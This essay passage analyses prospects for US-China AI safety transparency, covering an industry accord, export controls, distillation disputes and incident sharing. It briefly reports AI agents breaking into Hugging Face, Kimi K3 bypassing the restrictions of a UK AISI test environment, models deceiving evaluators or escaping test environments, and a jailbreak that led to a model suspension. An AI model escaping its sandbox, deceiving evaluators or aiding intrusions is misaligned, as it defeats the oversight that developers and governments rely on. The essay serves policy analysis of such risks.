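The most widely accepted promise of outside scrutiny so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29, 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended but didn't sign. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding".

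Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. A committee of independent board members will receive reports from both and see that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord had no deadlines at first. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they should check against are settled.

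Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that each company can choose the auditor and tests that suit it. This will make the results hard to compare. The auditors report to the board, and the Accord doesn't require them to share their findings with the public, the government or rivals. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

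Still, the Accord gets several rivals to accept similar burdens at the same time, which Anthropic couldn't do alone. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might later become law. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, so a company that fell behind could drop them. And an invitation from the president to discuss safety standards doesn't give the companies permission to agree on a pause.

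### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders also learn about AI companies from ordinary conversations with their staff. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

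The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also worried that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was discouraging other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers told METR and what the company's rules allowed. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling its secrets, and no company could let every employee decide which ones to give away. But evaluators need informal contact to do their work well, because an engineer might mention a strange result that they wouldn't have known to ask about in a formal report.

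Whatever happened in this case, OpenAI employees now have a strong reason to say less to outsiders. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman had announced only a month earlier that OpenAI would let independent evaluators in. Evaluators will learn little from employees who are afraid to talk. A company could reduce this fear by writing down what staff may tell an evaluator without permission, and by letting someone outside their chain of command settle doubtful cases before anyone is fired.

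### Companies that publish their weights

Most of the leading Chinese developers already publish their models' weights, which American companies guard more closely than anything else, so the Chinese developers have less to fear from theft. Publishing also helps a developer that is short of chips, because other people pay for the computers that run its models. But a company that publishes weights may still want to hide its training data, its methods and any accidents during development.

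Warnings about a model's flaws are also less useful to open-weight developers after release, because they can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. If somebody finds a jailbreak in a closed model, the developer can add a safeguard for all its customers the same day.

Regulation also affects companies' incentives. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that China's binding rules mostly apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. Regulators can inspect a provider's training data and algorithms, but publishing weights alone may not count as providing a service. A Chinese standards committee lists among the risks of AI models that deceive evaluators or escape from test environments, and it asks developers to check safety during training. Its guidance is not binding and gives outside evaluators no right to work inside a company.

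Chinese companies also face financial pressure. Z.ai and another developer, MiniMax, are listed on the stock market, and Moonshot has reportedly moved towards a listing. Zhao says companies that need to show growth have a reason to release models faster, while those that can't afford enough compute may postpone training.

Chinese companies have little reason to join Amodei's plan as it stands. It combines slower development with tighter limits on chip sales to China and on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. These companies would have to slow down while losing some of the means to catch up. Zhao thinks Beijing's criticism of the plan was aimed at this framing, not at any particular way of slowing down.

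An exchange of jailbreaks might be an easier place to start. A Chinese developer would benefit most just before publishing a model, when it could still fix the weights. American companies wouldn't know when that was, so they would have to share jailbreaks routinely. The same jailbreaks might work on the American companies' own models, so the companies would probably insist on fixing their models before giving the jailbreaks to a competitor.

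## When would governments accept transparency?

An AI company can share with foreign rivals only what its government allows. A government may refuse even an exchange that would make its own country safer, because it also cares whether its rival would gain more.

### Relative gains

Relative gains are what a state wins or loses compared with its rival, regardless of how much each gains in absolute terms. In 1972, for example, the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, objected to selling China equipment for a satellite ground station. An American company would have earned money from the sale, but Laird worried that the equipment would improve Chinese military communications.

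Scholars of international relations sometimes write this concern as a formula. If one state gains *a* from an exchange and its rival gains *b*, the first state values the exchange at *a* − *k*(*b* − *a*), where *k* measures how much it minds the rival gaining more. When *k* = 0, the state cares only about its own gain.

Suppose an American company could give Chinese developers a fix for a flaw in their test software. Fewer runaway agents would be worth 3 to the US. China would gain 5, because its companies would also save some work. At k = 1, the US values sharing the fix at 1 and agrees to it. At k = 2, the value is −1, so the US refuses and both countries are less safe than they would be with the fix. If China gave something in return that shifted one point to the US, such as an honest account of one of its own accidents, each country would gain 4 and the US would accept at any k.

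If both states have a k of 2, neither will accept a deal in which the other gains more than one and a half times as much as it does. Distrustful rivals therefore need exchanges that are nearly equal as well as useful. Such exchanges are hard to arrange with information, because neither side knows how much the other already has.

A state's k also varies with the subject. It is probably high for anything a rival could turn into military power, and low for protection against a third party, such as terrorists who want a biological weapon.

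### The American and Chinese positions

Trump told reporters on November 20 that "whoever wins SI wins". Taken literally, this means that only coming first matters, which makes k enormous. But *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they don't destroy trillions of dollars of value.

Bessent told CNBC the same day that the US must stay ahead, but that requiring a human in every major military operation had "nothing to do with competition". That kind of promise suits a government worried about relative gains, because neither side hands over any technology.

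Bessent also gave a defensive reason for staying ahead, claiming that any AI attack people see comes from Chinese models and that stronger American models are the best protection. The first claim is wrong as stated. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models, and Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) cites Anthropic's own analysis of attackers using Claude in increasingly complex cyber operations.

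According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that the two governments' relationship will allow. He still thinks dialogue could help them understand the risks and build some confidence.

Jeannette Chu, who used to oversee export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, makes a more self-interested case for talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her as saying that talks give the US "visibility" into China's progress, and asking why Americans would cut themselves off from learning China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This argument might persuade hawks in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to say less in the talks.

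China's foreign ministry supports the talks but not American leadership of them. In late September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an "important pathway" and asked for mutual respect, reciprocity and a central role for the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Two weeks earlier, he responded to American calls for a slowdown by criticising "fearmongering". China's main objection seems to be about who makes the rules. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the state newspaper China Daily compared the American plan to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

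A longer Chinese statement, an essay on the practical problems of governing AI globally, appeared on November 16 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that if AI began to improve itself rapidly, it might develop goals that people didn't intend and even threaten human survival.

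青原 blames "certain countries" for lowering trust and delaying work on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment through repeated export controls and exclusive clubs. The essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and moving on to harder ones as trust grows.

Hecker had a similar plan for the nuclear laboratories, but the exchange ended before its scientists got to warhead safety. An AI exchange that began with flood warnings could easily take too long as well. The Chinese government doesn't seem to insist on starting with less sensitive topics, though. Three days after the essay appeared, Xi and Trump reached their understanding on military AI, which is among the most sensitive topics in AI.

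### A danger both governments believe in

China's official concern about losing control of AI is older than the current American debate. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces it to a September 2024 safety framework, which said future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. A third version, in September 2026, warned that AI development was speeding itself up and could go beyond human control.

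This is fairly good evidence of real concern, since China published the first two versions before there was an American slowdown plan to respond to. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

Some Chinese executives think their companies are too far behind in AI to face its dangers yet. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies describe, and said its developers "may need to speed up" to feel them. If many officials agree with him, China's lag in AI delays cooperation.

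Events are weakening Xu's argument. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at UK AISI. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

A bigger problem is that each government also fears the other's AI. On September 13 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's essential computer systems. Bessent says much the same about Chinese models. Both fears are reasonable, but they give governments a reason to catch up or stay ahead. A government has a reason to help its rival only if it fears that its own models might escape or that criminals might use anyone's models.

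Even so, two countries that fear each other can agree on some things. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026) that the US and China don't need to trust each other before setting up an alert system for AI incidents, and only have to accept that both are vulnerable.

### A gap of the right size

The history of Intelsat suggests that a large lead makes ambitious collaboration easier. The US launched the first communications satellite in 1958, more than six years before the Soviet Union. It could offer its partners something they couldn't yet build, and they accepted its terms. But the leader also has the least reason to share, and followers have little reason to accept being permanently second.

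The earlier cases help to separate these effects.

| Case | American lead | Other country | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Monopoly | Soviet Union | Refused |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Several years | Allies | Joined on American terms |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Several years | Soviet Union | Stayed out, later set up a rival |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Small | Soviet Union | Each measured the other's test |
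| Warhead safety, 1990s | Large | China | Limited exchange, broken off |
| Warhead safety, 1990s | Small | Russia | Shared complex methods |

A country with a large lead attracted allies but not its main rival. Rivals cooperated more when they were roughly equal. The main exception came in 1962, when the US was well ahead in missiles and described its coded lock to the Soviet Union, but this gave away only a simple idea. Six cases are too few to be conclusive, especially since Russia in the 1990s was poor and no longer much of a rival. Still, they suggest that Intelsat is a better guide to a Western AGI project than to one that includes China.

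American models are now about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead is long enough to seem worth protecting, but short enough that sharing even one secret could noticeably reduce it. If the two countries were equal, the US would have no lead to lose. If sharing a safety method saved a follower one month of work, a leader six years ahead would lose about a seventieth of its lead, while a leader six months ahead would lose a sixth.

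China also has little reason to accept a junior position. McGuire points out that it is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. If China agreed to stop where it was, it would give up a real chance of parity.

American officials disagree about what the US lead over China in AI means. Trump puts it at a year or two, which should make sharing less risky, yet he opposes sharing. Bessent said in September that China "can never get ahead" because it copies American models, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). In the same week, the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that this copying threatened to "close the gap". Both could be right, because China could catch up by copying without overtaking the US. If so, the officials object to China coming close even if it never leads, which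 is a concern about relative gains.

With relations as distant as they are now, the US and China are much more likely to exchange things of similar value than to pool their work. These exchanges could include warnings, accident reports and fixes for shared software, as long as both sides supply them.

### Chips as an obstacle and an offer

American export controls are meant to preserve the gap. The Straits Times reports that the best chip China can buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, which requires a licence. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. Days later, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips".

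The controls make China less willing to slow down, but they haven't prevented narrow agreements. Xi criticised the controls in Lima in 2024 at the meeting where he and Biden agreed to keep nuclear decisions under human control, as KIOS reported. In 2026 the new restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen summit, which still produced the understanding on military AI.

The US could also offer China chips in return for transparency. The two countries have already used chips in trade talks. Cairns reported in July 2025 that the US had lifted a ban on selling China an important Nvidia chip, while China had suspended an antitrust investigation into the American company DuPont. A similar deal could allow more chips into data centres that are open to inspectors.

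But this offer may be losing value. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it wants to build its own chips, although he thinks its chip industry is many years behind. Trump said that if Americans don't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". If the US wants to trade access to chips for inspections, it would probably get more for them now than later. But it would be giving up some of its lead, so a government with a high k would still refuse.

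### Protecting secrets from a rival that copies

Even selling access to a model can let others copy some of its abilities. On September 8 America's NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones, "at an industrial scale". The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that the companies sent millions of requests, hid where they came from, and probably acted with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say Moonshot used large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

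China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In a statement quoted in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, it described distillation as common practice, said American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and accused Washington of using security agencies to protect private companies' interests. It threatened countermeasures if the US punished Chinese developers, but also offered to discuss AI "on the principles of equality".

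The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, and the American agencies agree. The agencies object to companies that evade blocks and break the terms of use. The ministry considers those terms unfair because they exclude whole regions. The two governments therefore disagree about whether an American company may refuse Chinese customers, and that disagreement is harder to settle than one about training methods.

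The recommended defences could also interfere with safety research. The agencies advise American companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that companies can switch suspects to weaker models without telling them. The warning signs include round-the-clock use and new accounts that immediately reach their limits. A Chinese laboratory running thousands of automated safety tests on an American model would look very similar, so it might unknowingly test the wrong model. Chinese researchers would need an explicit agreement with the company before anyone could rely on their tests.

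On June 12 the US government went further and shut out allies as well, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the US. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who would have lost access to the company's most capable models. To comply, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone.

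The US government was apparently worried about a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and argues that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The department lifted the order on June 30. By then, foreign governments had seen that American officials could cut off a model within hours and without a public explanation.

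### Political cover at home

A leader who shares information with a rival must be able to defend the decision at home. Trump may find this easier than most presidents because he talks constantly about beating China. Before the September summit, members of Congress and AI executives urged him to seek a safety framework with Xi, according to the Los Angeles Times. KJZZ reports that voters from both parties opposed unlimited growth of data centres in the midterm elections, but those voters don't necessarily support sharing information with China.

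That cover could disappear quickly. KJZZ describes a cabinet divided over chip sales, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in favour and Bessent more hawkish. Lutnick and Trump also faced criticism over their ties to Nvidia's former chief executive, who resigned in a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy. The Cox Report ended the nuclear exchange over leaks that the joint projects can't have caused, so a spying case unrelated to AI safety could also end an AI exchange.

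Xi's public statements give Chinese officials political cover to propose talks on loss of control of AI. He said in Shanghai in July that AI should "always remain under human control", and repeated the point in Washington and Shenzhen. These statements don't protect an official who proposes letting American inspectors into a Chinese data centre.

### A way to leave

Governments accept commitments more easily if they can get out of them. European governments joined Intelsat on poor terms partly because the US had promised to renegotiate. The Baruch Plan offered the Soviet Union nothing comparable.

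A government that leaves an information exchange prevents future losses but can't take back secrets it has already shared. Rivals can limit this risk by trading information in small pieces. If two governments promise each other ten accident reports and one sends all ten first, it could get nothing in return, whereas taking turns one report at a time limits either side's loss to a single report.

A country that leaves an agreement to limit training can get a head start. Suppose every member needs three months to prepare a large training run. A country that prepared secretly and left without warning would be three months ahead of the rest. If members had to give six months' notice and accept inspections until the last day, the others could be ready to start at the same time. The notice period would also give diplomats time to repair the agreement. A country could still ignore the notice requirement,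 so members would also need a way to detect preparations.

### What other countries can offer or withhold

Most countries have no frontier developer, so they have little to disclose and would benefit from what others disclose. Mail & Guardian argues that African and other developing countries may bear an unusually large share of the harm from fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks caused by models they didn't build.

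China is competing for developing countries' support. 青原 cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of AI venture capital. The essay promises developing countries computing power, training and simpler applications, and reports that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, was founded in Shanghai in 2026. Open weights help China's case because nobody can withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded. The June order made American models look less dependable by comparison.

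These countries can offer UN votes and legitimacy, both of which China wants more than the US does. Neither would make an American company open its records.

Middle powers with technical strengths have more to bargain with. Britain, for example, can offer testing. UK AISI helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before its release and has tested Kimi K3, so it knows something about the best American and Chinese models. If both governments trusted it, it could confirm one government's claim to the other without revealing the first government's secrets. But Britain is a close American ally, so China might prefer Singapore, which has less experience of testing but has already brought American and Chinese researchers together.

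The Netherlands can withhold the machines that print advanced chips, but doing so would seriously harm its own interests. Countries that host large data centres have a less drastic option. The November rules on remote access depend on knowing who rents the chips, and authorities in the host countries are well placed to find out. These countries could help enforce the rules, or help only in exchange for access to safety findings. This would work best if several countries acted together, because a company can fairly easily move its business out of a single strict country.

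### Would a serious accident help?

Many people expect governments to cooperate only after a disaster. The events of 2026 show that an accident can also make them more secretive.

Lim and Kok report that the July intrusion at Hugging Face led to more urgent calls for independent testing and common standards. The US and China agreed on their dialogue two months later. Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. In November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi while technical outages in the US were causing him political trouble and had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The timing doesn't prove that the intrusion or the outages caused the shift towards cooperation, since the two governments had already agreed to restart talks in May.

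In June, by contrast, the US responded to the discovery of a possible flaw by closing access. The difference may lie in what officials feared. If a government fears that foreigners will use a model's abilities, it can reduce the danger by shutting them out. But if agents escape from a test, keeping the details secret leaves other developers with the same weakness. A serious cyberattack by criminals using an American model could therefore lead to tighter controls, while an escape that affected several countries might lead them to share fixes.

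The June order may also have discouraged companies from reporting flaws. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that the government acted after Amazon and other companies warned it about jailbreaks. A company that finds a weakness in its own model now knows that it could lose every customer for more than two weeks if it tells the government. A rule stating in advance which flaws justify a suspension would reduce that fear.

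Who gets the blame would matter too. If an American agent shut down part of China's power grid, many Chinese officials would conclude that Chen had been right about American models and that China needed stronger ones of its own. A failure that damaged both countries, or a flaw in software that both used, would be easier to discuss. 青原 describes such cases in 2026, when flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries and incompatible reporting rules delayed the response.

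Governments are also least able to build trust during a crisis. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. An AI incident would leave less time to make contact, because an agent can spread to other computers while officials are still trying.
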